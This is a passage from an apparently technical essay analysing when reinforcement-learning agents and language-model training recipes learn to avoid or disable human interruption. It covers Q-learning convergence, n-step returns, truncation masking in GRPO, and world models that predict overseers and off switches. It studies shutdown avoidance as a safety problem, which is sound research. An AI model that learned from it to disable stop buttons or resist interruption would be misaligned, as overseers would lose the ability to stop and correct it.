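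This depends on one-step targets, but Farquhar and colleagues trained TreeQN on returns of up to five steps, so the targets included rewards from steps the agent had taken. In the corridor, a five-step target for setting out on the direct route is −5 + 49 = 44 if the robot gets past the overseer, and −5 + 47 = 42 if the overseer holds it after three steps. The average is 43, which halves the direct route's lead over the detour. With eight-step targets, the average would be 41.5, and the detour would score higher.

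ATreeC, the second system in the paper, uses the same tree to choose actions directly, but its outer update is A2C, the algorithm that learned to disable the interruption in the gridworld test. A guarantee for one outer update therefore does not apply to every agent with the same internal planner.

### Ties and small margins

If the switch were on the direct route, the robot would lose no reward by using it. Its expected return under Q* would be 44 whether or not it disabled the stop button, so both choices would be optimal. Orseau and Armstrong let the agent break ties arbitrarily. A network could therefore match Q* perfectly, use its planner's forecast to break the tie, and disable the button every time. It would still be safely interruptible by their definition, because its choices would still be optimal if the interruptions stopped.

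Even when there is no tie, the definition does not guarantee that the button will keep working. If the route past the switch took only 5 steps, it would be worth 45 under Q*, and the robot would disable the button as a side effect of taking the shortest path. Safe interruptibility prevents interruptions from biasing what the agent learns, but it does not give the agent a reason to protect the button.

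In the original corridor, the direct route is worth 2 points more than the detour, so small errors in the network's estimates can reverse their order. If the network underestimates the direct route by 1.1 and overestimates the detour by 1.1, it values them at 42.9 and 43.1 and takes the detour. Such small differences are not unusual. In the off-switch test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, using the button changed the plotted results by only 4 points, in an environment where the goal was worth 50.

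A simple inequality, which Hutter (2014) uses in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, shows how accurate the network has to be:

| max f(x) − max g(x) | ≤ max | f(x) − g(x) |

If *f* is the network's estimates and *g* the true values, taking the maximum cannot increase the largest error. Suppose each Q-value differs by at most δ from the immediate reward plus the network's own value for the next state. The error can then grow by at most δ with each step back from the end of the episode, so after 20 steps it is at most 20δ. To guarantee that the direct route still has the higher estimate, twice this error must be less than its 2-point lead, so δ must be below 0.05. This is a worst-case bound, and in practice many errors would partly cancel.

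But errors caused by a planner that expects interruptions would all favour the detour. If the planner predicts that the overseer will stop the robot with probability p, the direct route is worth 44 − 64p, which is less than the detour's 42 when p is greater than 1/32. So even if training removed most of the forecast's influence, the robot would still disable the button if the remaining influence were equivalent to a 4% chance of interruption.

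The designers might not notice this from the rewards. A robot that takes the detour loses less than 5% of its return on the uninterrupted task. Its average return rises from 12 to 42 while the overseer is still intervening, which looks like progress. The theorem rules out such an error in the limit, but training stops after a finite number of steps. Langlois and Everitt saw Virtual Sarsa waver similarly even when it stored its values in a table.

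### Situations that training never reached

Suppose the robot has learned to leave the switch alone, and its owners move it to another building, where it can disable the stop button by unplugging a cable. This again adds two steps, and Q* for the new building is still higher for the direct route, at 44 to 42, but the outer update has never compared the network's outputs with these values. A table would still contain the programmer's initial values for the new building, whereas a network calculates its outputs from weights it learned elsewhere. If those weights implement a planner, the outputs depend on how the planner works.

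Two planners that behaved identically in the first building could now differ. A planner whose world model omits interruptions takes the direct route. Another might predict interruptions but have learned to give a low score to anything involving the switch. That low score was enough to match Q* in training, but it does not apply to a cable, so this planner may unplug the cable. Nothing in the training data would have made the outer update favor one of these planners over the other.

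Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the same problem with an agent that earns rewards for reaching doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things do equally well. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the two agents go to different places. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a planner will tend to keep pursuing its learned objective after such a change, because it computes its actions from that objective.

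Agents can also fail in unfamiliar situations without pursuing any goal competently. In another test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, researchers trained agents to cross a bridge over lava and then shifted the bridge by one cell. Average returns fell to −72.5 for Rainbow and −78.5 for A2C. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. These were small networks with two hidden layers, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems, but it shows that good behaviour in training can disappear after a small change. An agent that fails in this way would disable a stop button only by accident, whereas a planner that still worked could do it deliberately.

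### An agent with a memory

When an agent can see only part of its surroundings, it may need to remember what it saw earlier. A recurrent network does this by carrying information forward, so the agent's choice can depend on the entire history of actions, observations and rewards. The proof for Q-learning requires the agent to visit every state infinitely often. If each history counts as a state, the agent can't do this because, as Hutter puts it, "no history ever repeats".

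One might expect memory to defeat the guarantee, since an agent that remembers interruptions can predict more of them. But the optimal values over histories ignore future interruptions too. They satisfy

Q*(h, a) = E[ r + γ max over a′ of Q*(h′, a′) ]

where h′ is the history h extended by action *a* and what the agent then observes. The expectation covers the environment's response to an executed action, and the maximum assumes that the agent will choose freely afterwards. Neither depends on how often the overseer presses the button. If the overseer has stopped the robot on 500 of its last 1,000 trips, the history contains all 500 interruptions, but Q* still puts the direct route at 44. Orseau and Armstrong state their definition and Theorem 7 for policies that depend on whole histories, so the optimal policy is safely interruptible even with a perfect memory.

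The idealised planner in their Theorem 18 also has a complete memory. It goes through a fixed list of all computable deterministic environments, finds the first one consistent with its history, and follows the optimal policy for that environment. It occasionally explores with bursts of random actions, which become longer over time. The probability that an interruption works rises towards 1 slowly enough that some long bursts still run uninterrupted, so the planner can keep ruling out wrong environments.

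This planner uses a world model and remembers every interruption, but it doesn't try to prevent them. Its candidate environments predict what follows from executed actions, and it plans as if it will execute the actions it chooses. The planner in the corridor also predicts that someone else will sometimes determine its actions. The two planners behave differently because of this prediction, not because one has better memory or longer foresight.

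Real agents have to compress their histories into a limited memory, called the agent state. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms for partly observed problems use one, according to *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024). Histories that differ in important ways may then share an agent state. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that Q-learning still converges to the optimal values if all the histories in an agent state have the same optimal values for each action, but leaves open whether the proof extends to histories whose optimal values are only approximately equal.

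With a less accurate memory, Q-learning can settle on values other than Q*. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) shows that recurrent Q-learning converges, and relates the quality of the result to the errors in the agent state. *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) shows that for a simple version of such algorithms, the result depends on how often the data-collecting policy reaches each situation. An overseer's interruptions are part of that policy, so they can influence the learned values even if they never enter a target through the successor action.

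Suppose two doors look identical to a robot, and its memory does not record which one it has reached. Going through door X is worth 40 and going through door Y is worth 10. If the robot reaches both equally often, it values going through at 25. Now suppose the overseer stops three out of every four trips to door X before the robot arrives. The robot then reaches Y four times as often as X, and its estimate becomes

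(1 × 40 + 4 × 10) / 5 = 16

If another job is worth 20, the robot now prefers that job, although it would have gone to the doors without interruptions. Its values depend on the interruptions even though it uses ordinary one-step Q-learning. A memory that distinguished the two doors would remove this effect.

### What avoidance requires

A learned planner can avoid interruptions it foresees even when the outer update ignores them, but only under four conditions. The first is that its world model includes the interruptions. If the robot in the corridor does not foresee being held, it values the direct route at 44 and has no reason to take the detour.

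The planner also has no reason to avoid an interruption unless it sets back the planner's learned objective. A robot whose objective is to reach the goal fails if it is held in place, but if its objective were to save battery power, it might lose nothing by standing still, and doing so could even help.

The planner must also have an action that it expects to prevent the interruption without losing too much reward. In the corridor, almost any loss is acceptable, because a detour that disables the button and reaches the goal within 20 steps returns at least 30, far more than the 12 that the planner expects from the direct route.

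Finally, training must have failed to remove the behaviour. This can happen if avoidance does not reduce reward, if it reduces reward by less than the network's errors, if the situation never came up in training, or if the agent's memory does not distinguish situations with different values. The convergence theorems bear directly only on whether training removes the behaviour. They do not determine the planner's goal or what its world model contains.

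## Which conditions of the proof fail in real training?

The convergence proof for Q-learning guarantees that training removes interruption avoidance, but only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, stores its values in a table, and uses an update that looks one step ahead. In *The Veto Variable*, a theoretical paper on why goal-directed systems might resist human override, Clark (2026) calls the guarantee "algorithm-specific and asymptotic", meaning that it covers particular update rules and describes what they learn in the limit of endless training. This description comes from a review of earlier work, not a new experiment, but it matches the theorems.

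### A button that must sometimes fail

The probability θ that the button works has to rise slowly, so that the agent can still explore. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that are slow enough. One depends on the total number of steps, t, and the other on the number of visits to the current state, n:

θ = 1 − c′ / log t  or  θ = 1 − c′ / √n

Here log is the natural logarithm, and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent's rate of random exploration shrinks in step, as c / log t or c / √n. With c′ = 1, the schedules give:

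| Share of interruptions obeyed | Steps needed (log t) | Visits to the state needed (√n) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 22,000 | 100 |
| 99% | about 3 × 10⁴³ | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | about 10⁴³⁴ | 1,000,000 |

Under the first schedule, an agent that had taken a billion steps per second since the Big Bang would still obey only 98.4% of interruptions. The idealised planner in Theorem 18 uses almost the same schedule. If Orseau and Armstrong had kept the original planner's exploration rate, they would have needed a slower schedule, θ = 1 − 1/log(log t), under which an agent would obey 90% of interruptions only after about 10⁹⁵⁶⁶ steps.

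The reason for the slow growth is that the agent has to try each action infinitely often. Suppose the overseer presses the button on every visit to some state with m available actions. The agent tries an action it does not currently prefer only if the button fails and exploration happens to pick that action:

P(try) = (1/m) × (c/√n) × (c′/√n) = cc′ / (mn)

The sum of 1/n over all visits grows without limit, so the agent keeps returning to every action. If θ rose faster, as 1 − 1/n, the terms would shrink like 1/n^1.5 and their sum would never exceed 2.62. With four actions, the agent would then try each neglected action an average of 0.65 times in total. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether a faster schedule could keep some weaker guarantee.

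At a dangerous spot such as a cliff edge, even the permitted schedule lets many interruptions fail and yields little exploration. With four actions and c = c′ = 1, the button fails about 199 times in the first 10,000 visits, yet the agent tries each neglected action only 2.4 times on average. If designers set c′ to 0.01 so that the agent obeys at least 99% of interruptions from the first visit, the expected number of tries drops to 0.02.

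Most designers would want a button that always works, so suppose the overseer in the previous section's corridor now stops the robot on every trip. The robot never steps past the overseer while the button is active, so the table entry for that step keeps whatever value the programmer gave it. That arbitrary value determines whether the robot learns to avoid interruption. If it is 0, the direct route is worth −3 + 0 = −3 and the detour is worth 42, so the robot learns through ordinary Q-learning to disable the button. If it is 50, the direct route is worth 47 and the robot leaves the button alone.

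Large environments break the condition even without an overseer. Daley, Hickert and Amato (2021) found in *Stratified Experience Replay* that agents playing Atari games encounter most combinations of state and action at most once. Under the second schedule with c′ = 1, θ is 0 on the first visit to a state, so the button would hardly ever work in these games. To cope with so many new situations, an agent must apply what it learned in similar ones, and it uses the neural network to do this.

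### When a network replaces the table

When an agent keeps its values in a table, correcting one entry doesn't change the others, so if interruptions make a situation rarer, the agent learns that situation's value more slowly but still learns the right one. Daley and colleagues show that this no longer holds for a deep Q-network (DQN), the basic version of Q-learning with a neural network. A DQN learns from a store of past experience, and the expected size of each correction includes an extra factor, Pr(s, a), which is how often that state and action occur in the store. When the network cannot fit every value exactly, it fits the values of common states and actions better, and interruptions change which ones are common.

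*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) shows how much this can matter with a small example that has two states. In the first state, action *a* gives a reward of 100 and nearly always ends the episode, while *b* gives −10 and leads to the second state. There, *a* gives −35 and *b* gives 30. The agent should choose *a* in the first state and *b* in the second. But its value function has only three weights to represent four values, which forces the value of *a* in the second state to be 1.25 times its value in the first.

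Santos and colleagues trained the agent on fixed datasets and varied how often *a* appeared in each state. When *a* was about equally common in the two states, the agent chose correctly in both. When more than about 65% of the examples of *a* came from the first state, it chose wrongly in both.

An overseer can cause exactly this shift. Suppose the data contain 1,000 examples of *a* in each state, and designers then collect a second set with an overseer who blocks *a* half the time in the second state, where it does harm. Only 500 examples of *a* in the second state remain, so 67% now come from the first. Solving the Q-learning equations for both sets gives:

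| | Correct value | Learned without interruptions | Learned with interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* in the first state | 100.3 | 22.1 | 44.2 |
| *b* in the first state | 20 | 20 | 45.2 |
| *a* in the second state | −35 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| *b* in the second state | 30 | 30 | 30 |

After the interruptions, the agent goes to the second state and chooses *a*, the action that the overseer was blocking. It does this even though the update is still one-step Q-learning and no target includes an imposed action. The interruptions removed some of the evidence that *a* is harmful, and because the two states share a weight, the good results from the first state raised the estimated value of *a* in the second.

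Daley and colleagues propose a remedy that would work here, which is to pick a state-action pair uniformly at random and then pick one of that pair's stored experiences. Both examples of *a* would then count equally, however often the overseer intervened. But the method needs at least one experience of each pair, and its benefits in Atari games were modest because so few pairs recur.

The network in the example lacks a weight it would need to represent all four values, but a larger network doesn't remove the dependence on data. Santos and colleagues tested networks with enough capacity to represent the optimal values in six small environments, and DQN still did badly when its data covered too few situations. Adding at least one example of every combination helped a great deal, but results still got worse as the data differed more from what an optimal policy would produce. Interruptions that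 stop an agent on its best route increase that difference. These experiments used fixed datasets and had no overseer. *DisCor* (2020) reports that the distribution of data can also have drastic effects when a Q-learning agent gathers its own experience.

### Returns that include the interruption

One-step targets pass information about a distant reward back slowly, so many deep Q-learning systems use n-step returns instead, which also reflect any actions that an overseer imposed along the way. *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a formula for the resulting error when both policies are deterministic:

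error = Σ γⁱ [ Q(sᵢ, target action) − Q(sᵢ, executed action) ],  for i from 1 to n − 1

The target action is the one that the learned policy would have chosen, so each term is the value lost by doing something else.

In the corridor, when the overseer holds the robot, it loses 1 point in each of the first 14 held steps, because it could still reach the goal afterwards. It loses 50 in the fifteenth, because it no longer has time to get there, and nothing after that. These losses total 64, the full difference between 44 and −20. A return that runs to the end of the episode therefore matches the realistic forecast of 12 for the direct route and 42 for the detour, so a robot trained on it learns to disable the button.

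Shorter returns include less of the interruption, but the eight-step target in the previous section was already long enough to favour the detour. A 10-step target lowers the value of the direct route further, to 40.5, and a 20-step target covers the whole episode. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) reports that algorithms for Atari commonly use 10 steps and some use 20. It also reports that almost all methods that use long returns from stored experience apply no correction. Rainbow and R2D2, two well-known descendants of DQN, use uncorrected returns, according to *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* (2019).

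*Q(λ) with Off-Policy Corrections* (2016) describes one correction, which adds to each reward the value lost by taking the executed action. On an interrupted trip through the corridor, this adds 64 points to the return of −20, restoring it to 44, but only if the agent's estimates are already accurate, which they are not early in training.

Engineers leave the correction out because training often works better without it. The targets are less noisy, although training converges to somewhat wrong values. *Adaptive Trade-Offs in Off-Policy Learning* cites experiments in which uncorrected returns frequently beat corrected ones, and *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) found that uncorrected returns helped even when the agent learned entirely from old data. *Understanding Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that n-step Q-learning is not quite an off-policy method,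 since it doesn't correct for the difference between the two policies.

### Deleting the interrupted episodes

Leaving out the interrupted episodes does not solve the problem, as the small MDP in the introduction showed. Ignoring discounting, action *b* always earns ½, while action *a* is equally likely to earn ⅔ or to lead to an interruption and earn nothing. Once the designers delete the interrupted episodes, the agent switches from *b* to *a*. Its real average reward falls from ½ to ⅓, and the share of its episodes that end in an interruption rises from zero to half.

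The bias doesn't fade as the button becomes more reliable. If an interruption on tails takes effect with probability θ, the surviving episodes put the value of *a* at

½ × ⅔ ÷ [ ½ + ½(1 − θ) ] = ⅔ ÷ (2 − θ)

This exceeds ½ once θ is greater than ⅔. Safe interruptibility requires θ to approach 1, so the deletion eventually misleads the agent, even if it did no harm at first. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes a related problem with its own safety score, which counts only uninterrupted episodes and could introduce a bias if used as a training objective.

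### Masked responses in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same choice when a response runs too long. The training software cuts off a response when it reaches a maximum number of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The cutoff resembles an interruption because it stops the model where it would have continued, but it follows a fixed rule, regardless of whether the response is going well. Cut-off responses usually lack a final answer, so an automatic checker marks them as wrong.

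*DAPO* (2025), an openly published training recipe from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, argues that this penalises sound reasoning for being long. It masks truncated responses so that they contribute nothing to the update. Masking raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 30 to 36. The final recipe again discourages long responses, though less abruptly, with a penalty that grows as a response approaches the limit. After this later addition, the score rose from 38 to 41.

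*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes what happens with and without the mask. The report splits the expected reward for a problem into two factors:

expected reward = P(not truncated) × P(correct, given not truncated)

If truncated responses aren't masked in training, a model can raise its overall accuracy by being truncated less often or by giving better answers. In a run with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the software truncated about 40% of responses at the start. Over the first 100 steps, the truncation rate fell sharply and overall accuracy rose, but the accuracy of completed responses dropped. The model learned to avoid the cutoff first and to give better answers only later. This is a mild form of interruption avoidance, and it arose without a separate reward.

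The Skywork researchers then used a mask to remove truncated responses from the calculation. Completed responses became more accurate, but the software truncated more responses and overall accuracy fell, as in the coin-toss example. Overall accuracy kept rising with a second version of the mask, which kept truncated responses in the group average but excluded them from the update. The researchers finally used no mask, because penalising truncation made responses shorter without preventing later improvement.

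Suppose a model can solve a problem by a short method, which always finishes and is right 60% of the time, or by a long method, which the limit cuts off half the time. The long method is right in 90% of the responses that finish, and would be right in 20% of the others if the software let them finish. Its overall accuracy is therefore 45% with the limit and 55% without it, so the short method is better either way. But masking removes the truncated responses from training, which makes the long method appear to be right 90% of the time, so training favors it over the short one.

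Masking also lengthened responses in most other experiments. In *VL Norm* (2025), the masked version of DAPO produced the longest responses of the methods compared, probably because excessive length carried no penalty. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, found that masking more of the truncated responses made lengths grow faster and settle closer to the limit. But in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), masking lengthened responses with a limit of 20,000 tokens and shortened them with a limit of 8,000. At the higher limit, the mask mainly removed unproductive responses, such as those stuck in repetition, so the effect seems to depend on which responses reach the limit.

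Whether masking improves accuracy also depends on the setting. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), a model trained without masking under a 32,000-token limit wrote more concise answers than one trained with it and still did better, especially on coding tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes a run in which so many good responses reached the limit that masking discarded most of the data and learning stalled. The solution was to raise the limit, which leaves fewer interruptions to correct for.

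### Policy gradients

These language models learn by policy-gradient methods like REINFORCE, which make actions that led to high scores more likely. These methods do not take a maximum over the next actions, and the 2016 proof does not cover them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* classes them with Sarsa as not safely interruptible, although a simple modification can sometimes fix this.

A widely used version for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), on which both DAPO and Skywork build. The model produces a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response receives an advantage:

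advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes every token in a response more probable if the response's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Since the reward comes from the response as executed, an interruption affects the credit for every token before it.

In the corridor, a group might contain two direct trips, one of which the overseer interrupts, and two detours. The returns are 44, −20, 42 and 42, with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 27.1. The direct trips receive advantages of 0.63 and −1.73, and each detour receives 0.55. The direct trips' advantages average −0.55, so the update moves the robot towards disabling the button.

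The effect of masking depends on whether the interrupted trip still counts toward the mean. If designers delete the trip before calculating the mean, the remaining direct trip gets an advantage of 1.41 and each detour gets −0.71, so the robot learns to leave the button alone. This works because the overseer in the corridor interrupts at random, not when a trip is going badly. If designers keep the interrupted trip in the mean and only set its own advantage to zero, the two direct trips contribute a total of 0.63 and the two detours a total of 1.11, so the detour still gains. This second version, which worked better against truncation, would therefore teach the robot to avoid interruptions.

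Leading developers keep many training details secret, so published recipes are the best evidence of current practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the DAPO techniques, including the truncation mask, as standard components for training language-model agents. Skywork's researchers moved closer to purely on-policy training because reusing a batch for several updates reduced the variety of the model's responses too quickly and lowered test scores.

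Some developers now intervene during training so that the model will learn from the interventions, whereas a safely interruptible agent is supposed to ignore their effects. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) trains agents on a mixture of ordinary GRPO attempts and attempts altered by an intervention, to teach them things they could not yet do alone. Because the altered attempts come from a different policy, the method multiplies their advantages by a bounded weight for each token. The weight changes how strongly an altered attempt counts, but it does not replace the reward with what the agent would have earned uninterrupted.

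Even without a guarantee, a policy-gradient agent may not learn to avoid interruptions. The update can only reinforce behaviour that occurs during training, so some attempts must make an interruption less likely and score better than the rest. If the robot never tries the detour, or if the designers give interrupted trips the reward they would have earned by continuing, disabling the button no longer has the advantage calculated above.

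## How do interruptions get into a learned world model?

A learned planner has a reason to avoid interruptions only if its world model predicts them. Planning ahead does not produce these predictions by itself, because a model can correctly forecast the result of every action but omit the possibility that somebody will replace the action. Orseau and Armstrong adapted an idealised planner of this kind and proved, in Theorem 18, that it is safely interruptible in the weak sense.

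### A planner that leaves its own interruptions out

For their ideal planner, Orseau and Armstrong started from an agent by Lattimore and Hutter that works down a fixed list of environments and always follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. They chose it over the obvious candidate, Hutter's earlier theoretical agent AIXI, because AIXI does not explore enough to guarantee that it eventually behaves optimally. AIXI assigns a probability to every computable environment, revises these probabilities as observations come in, and uses them to plan far ahead.

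Each environment on the list predicts the next observation from past observations and executed actions. If an interruption makes a robot stand still, its history records "stand still" followed by a view of the same wall, and the true environment predicts that view. Interruptions therefore never rule out the true environment, so the agent can't move past it on the list. After a finite number of moves down the list, the agent settles on either the true environment or one above it.

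The agent may settle on the wrong environment. If a door is locked in that environment but open in reality, the agent never tries it and never finds out. Exploration solves this. At step t, the agent starts a burst of log t random actions with probability about 1/(2√t). In the first million steps it starts about 1,000 bursts of at most 14 steps each, so it spends no more than about 1.4% of its time exploring, and this share keeps falling.

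The first half of the proof shows that exploration barely affects long-run performance, because the agent follows its settled policy on nearly every step. The second half shows by contradiction that this policy is as good as the optimal one. If the policy kept falling short by some fixed amount, the agent would have settled on a wrong environment, and it could expose the error within a fixed number of steps by following the best policy for either that environment or the true one. Sooner or later, a random burst of exploration would contain exactly those actions, and no interruption would take effect while it lasted. The wrong environment would then be inconsistent with the history, so the agent could not have settled on it.

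Such bursts are very rare. Suppose exposing the error takes three particular steps, the agent has four actions, and the overseer constantly tries to interrupt it. After a million steps, the probability that a suitable burst starts at any given step is about 3 in a billion, and the agent would have to wait roughly a trillion steps for the first one. These probabilities still add up to infinity over an endless run, which is all the proof requires.

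Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption scheme as part of the agent rather than the environment, so the planner's model of the environment does not have to include it. The planner always assumes that it will execute the actions it chooses, so it has no reason to prevent interruptions, even if it observes the signal that triggers them.

A world model learned from data has no such built-in separation. Interruptions can enter it through training records that list the wrong action, forecasts of the agent's own behaviour, visible traces of past interruptions, and text the network learned from before reinforcement learning began.

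### Overrides that look like physics

In the corridor example, an overseer stops the robot on half of its trips along the direct route, and a switch on the longer detour disables the stop button. Suppose designers train a world model on 1,000 trips along the direct route. On each trip the robot chooses "forward" when it reaches the overseer, and on 500 of them the overseer makes it stand still instead. What the model learns depends on which action the designers record:

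| Recorded action | Records of "forward" at that point | Robot moved forward | Predicted value of the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 500 | 500 (100%) | 44 |
| Chosen | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 12 |

If the model is trained on executed actions, it learns that "forward" always works and "stand still" never moves the robot. A planner using this model takes the direct route, which it values above the detour's 42. If the model is trained on chosen actions, it learns that "forward" fails half the time where the overseer intervenes, as if the wheels had locked. If it also learns that a robot stopped there stays stopped, the planner values the direct route at 12 and takes the detour.

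Designers who build the model themselves can avoid this problem by recording the executed action, but only if they know what it was. If a mechanical brake stops the robot after its software has recorded "forward", the record is wrong even though no one decided to record chosen actions instead of executed ones.

Langlois and Everitt point out that recording the chosen action turns an override into an ordinary feature of the environment only when the override depends on what the policy does in the current state. In their Simulation-Oversight environment, the supervisor forces the agent to abort in reality because of what its policy would do in the simulation. As the policy changes during training, the same choice in reality may succeed at one time and fail at another, so no fixed transition probability describes its outcome. A model trained on chosen actions would presumably learn an average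 over the policies that produced its training data.

If the world model is implicit in a policy network, designers can correct the training data but have less control over what the network learns from it. A network with memory can compare the action it selected with what happened next. If it selected "forward" and the view did not change, that mismatch is evidence of an override, even if the outer update credits the outcome to "stand still". This is an inference from what such a network observes, not a published result.

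### The cost of ignoring every change

The whisky environment shows that recording executed actions everywhere would be a mistake. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller grid than the original, so they biased the drunk agent's random moves away from the goal to make drinking a disadvantage. Agents trained with the algorithms that leave the off switch alone still headed for the whisky.

The same thing can happen to a planner. Suppose the robot's corridor has no overseer but contains a flask worth 5 points, and drinking from it adds 10 steps of stumbling to the trip. A model trained on executed actions predicts that the robot will go wherever it chooses to go, so its estimate of the trip's value is 49 with the flask and 44 without. The true value with the flask is 39. A model trained on chosen actions would predict 39, provided it can detect when the robot is drunk. But training on chosen actions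 also makes the robot disable the stop button in the other corridor.

To get both cases right, designers would have to record the executed action when an overseer intervenes and the chosen action when a motor fails or a wheel slips. This requires knowing why the two actions differed each time. A robot that ignored every such difference would not learn to avoid damaging itself.

### Forecasts of the planner's own actions

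Some world models predict the agent's actions as well as what it will observe. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes such systems, known as world-action models. Leaving out the task, the joint probability they learn can be split into a policy and a model of the environment:

p(action, next observation | history) = p(action | history) × p(next observation | history, action)

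We can only infer how interruptions would affect such a model. If the records contain executed actions, the environment part is free of interruptions and predicts that "forward" always works. The policy part learns from the same records, but it learns the robot's own policy and the overseer's interventions as a single pattern of behaviour, so it predicts that when the robot reaches the overseer it will go forward half the time and stand still the other half.

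A planner that chooses every future action itself never uses this forecast. But searching through all possible futures takes a lot of computation, so a planner may search a few steps ahead and rely on predicted behaviour after that. In the corridor, the overseer intervenes on the fourth step. A planner that searches four steps ahead chooses "forward" for that step and values the direct route at 44, while one that searches only three steps ahead uses the forecast for the fourth and values the route at 12. The two planners' values differ in the same way as Q-learning's target and the empirical policy value.

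Designers can keep interruptions out of the world model in a planner they have written by training the policy part to predict chosen actions and the environment part to predict the results of executed actions. Safe Sarsa does something similar when it draws its next action from the agent's own policy. Models trained on video without action labels don't allow this separation. Zhu notes that they implicitly average over the behaviour in their data. If half the robots in the videos stop at a certain place, the model predicts stopping there but cannot distinguish robots that chose to stop from robots that an overseer stopped.

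Nobody specifies how a policy network that has learned to plan fills in its own later actions. It might assume that it will choose them freely, or it might use whatever forecast of its behaviour its weights already contain. One-step Q-learning corrects the resulting values in situations that come up in training, but it does not require either method.

### Visible traces

The 2016 definition assumes that an interruption changes only the agent's action, but many real interruptions also change what the agent observes. For example, a person walks towards the button, the power goes off, or the clock jumps ahead by an hour.

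A planner that assumes it will always choose its own actions has no reason to avoid an interruption, even when it sees warning signs. It can predict that a person will reach the button and still plan to carry on afterwards. But if the planner also forecasts its own behaviour, warning signs make that forecast more precise. Suppose the robot can see from the start whether the overseer is at the button, and the overseer always stops it when present. The robot then expects a return of −20 from the direct route when the overseer is there and 44 when nobody is. It takes the detour only when the overseer is there, and its average return of 43 is higher than if it always took the detour. A test with nobody at the button would miss this avoidance, because the robot would take the direct route.

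The physical effects of an interruption are a bigger problem, because they can change the task itself. If the overseer stops the robot by cutting the power to its wheels, the robot can execute "forward" and stay where it is. The loss of power is then part of the environment, and the optimal value of the direct route really is 12. The convergence theorem would guarantee that ordinary tabular Q-learning learns to use the switch. The idealised planner in Theorem 18 would also learn to prevent a power cut that was part of its environment, if exploration revealed how.

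Designers can remove many of these effects by stopping the robot with a command that replaces the motor action and leaves the power on. Warning signs are harder to remove, since a robot that cannot see people may run into them. If the model is implicit in a network, designers still control the sensors and the stopping mechanism, but they cannot easily determine which signs the network uses or what it predicts from them.

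Sometimes an agent should prepare for an interruption, which a planner cannot do if its model leaves out all interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that people interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The agent should not resist, but it should finish or secure its current task beforehand to minimize the harm from the interruption. They left this case open and thought it might require a completely different solution.

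### Knowledge from before reinforcement learning

Many designers start with a network already trained on large amounts of text and images. Zhu gives the examples of RT-2 and OpenVLA, two robot-control systems whose designers trained existing vision-language models on demonstrations. The text used to train language models describes events, actions and their consequences, so learning to predict it may also teach a network how actions change the world.

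Such text also describes supervisors, off switches and people turning machines off. A network could therefore predict an interruption before anyone had interrupted it. This is the situation Yudkowsky's objection describes. In the corridor, even a 5% predicted chance of being stopped would make the detour look better.

A Q-table's initial values make no difference in the limit, because repeated updates replace them. Reinforcement learning also changes a pretrained network's predictions, but how much they change depends on the training data and how the network generalises from it. Its 5% expectation might disappear in the corridor where it trained but still affect its choices in another building.

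If the world model is a separate component, designers can train it only on the robot's own records, without the pretrained network. Otherwise they would have to filter the pretraining text, which would be hard to do completely. Removing every account of shutdown would also remove useful facts about people and machines, and a network might still infer that shutdown is possible from the facts that machines need electricity and that people can unplug them. Designers could avoid the problem by training the policy network from scratch, but would lose the benefits of pretraining.

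### What a general agent's policy encodes

An agent can learn a world model, which interruptions could then enter, even if its designers never built one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that performs well enough on a wide range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works, whatever its architecture or training method.

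Their goals are sequences of steps, such as fetching a box, shelving it and returning to the charger, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent satisfies the regret condition if, for every goal up to that depth,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

If the best possible agent achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, and a way to get from any state to any other.

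The proof is a procedure for extracting the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know how often "forward" moves a robot from one cell to the next. We give the robot a goal that requires it to try this 50 times, going back after each attempt, and to bet on the result with its first action. One action is a bet that at most k attempts will succeed, and another that more than k will. We repeat this for every k from 0 to 50.

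If "forward" works half the time, the best agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 24 and switches at k = 25. Dividing 25 by 50 gives the correct probability. If "forward" always works, it does not switch until k = 50. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the regret condition limits how far off it can be. The error in the recovered probability P is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

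Fifty attempts correspond to a depth of 101. At that depth, with P = ½ and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 7.5 percentage points of the true value. At a depth of 1,001, it is within 2.4 points. The procedure uses only the agent's choices, so it doesn't need the network's weights.

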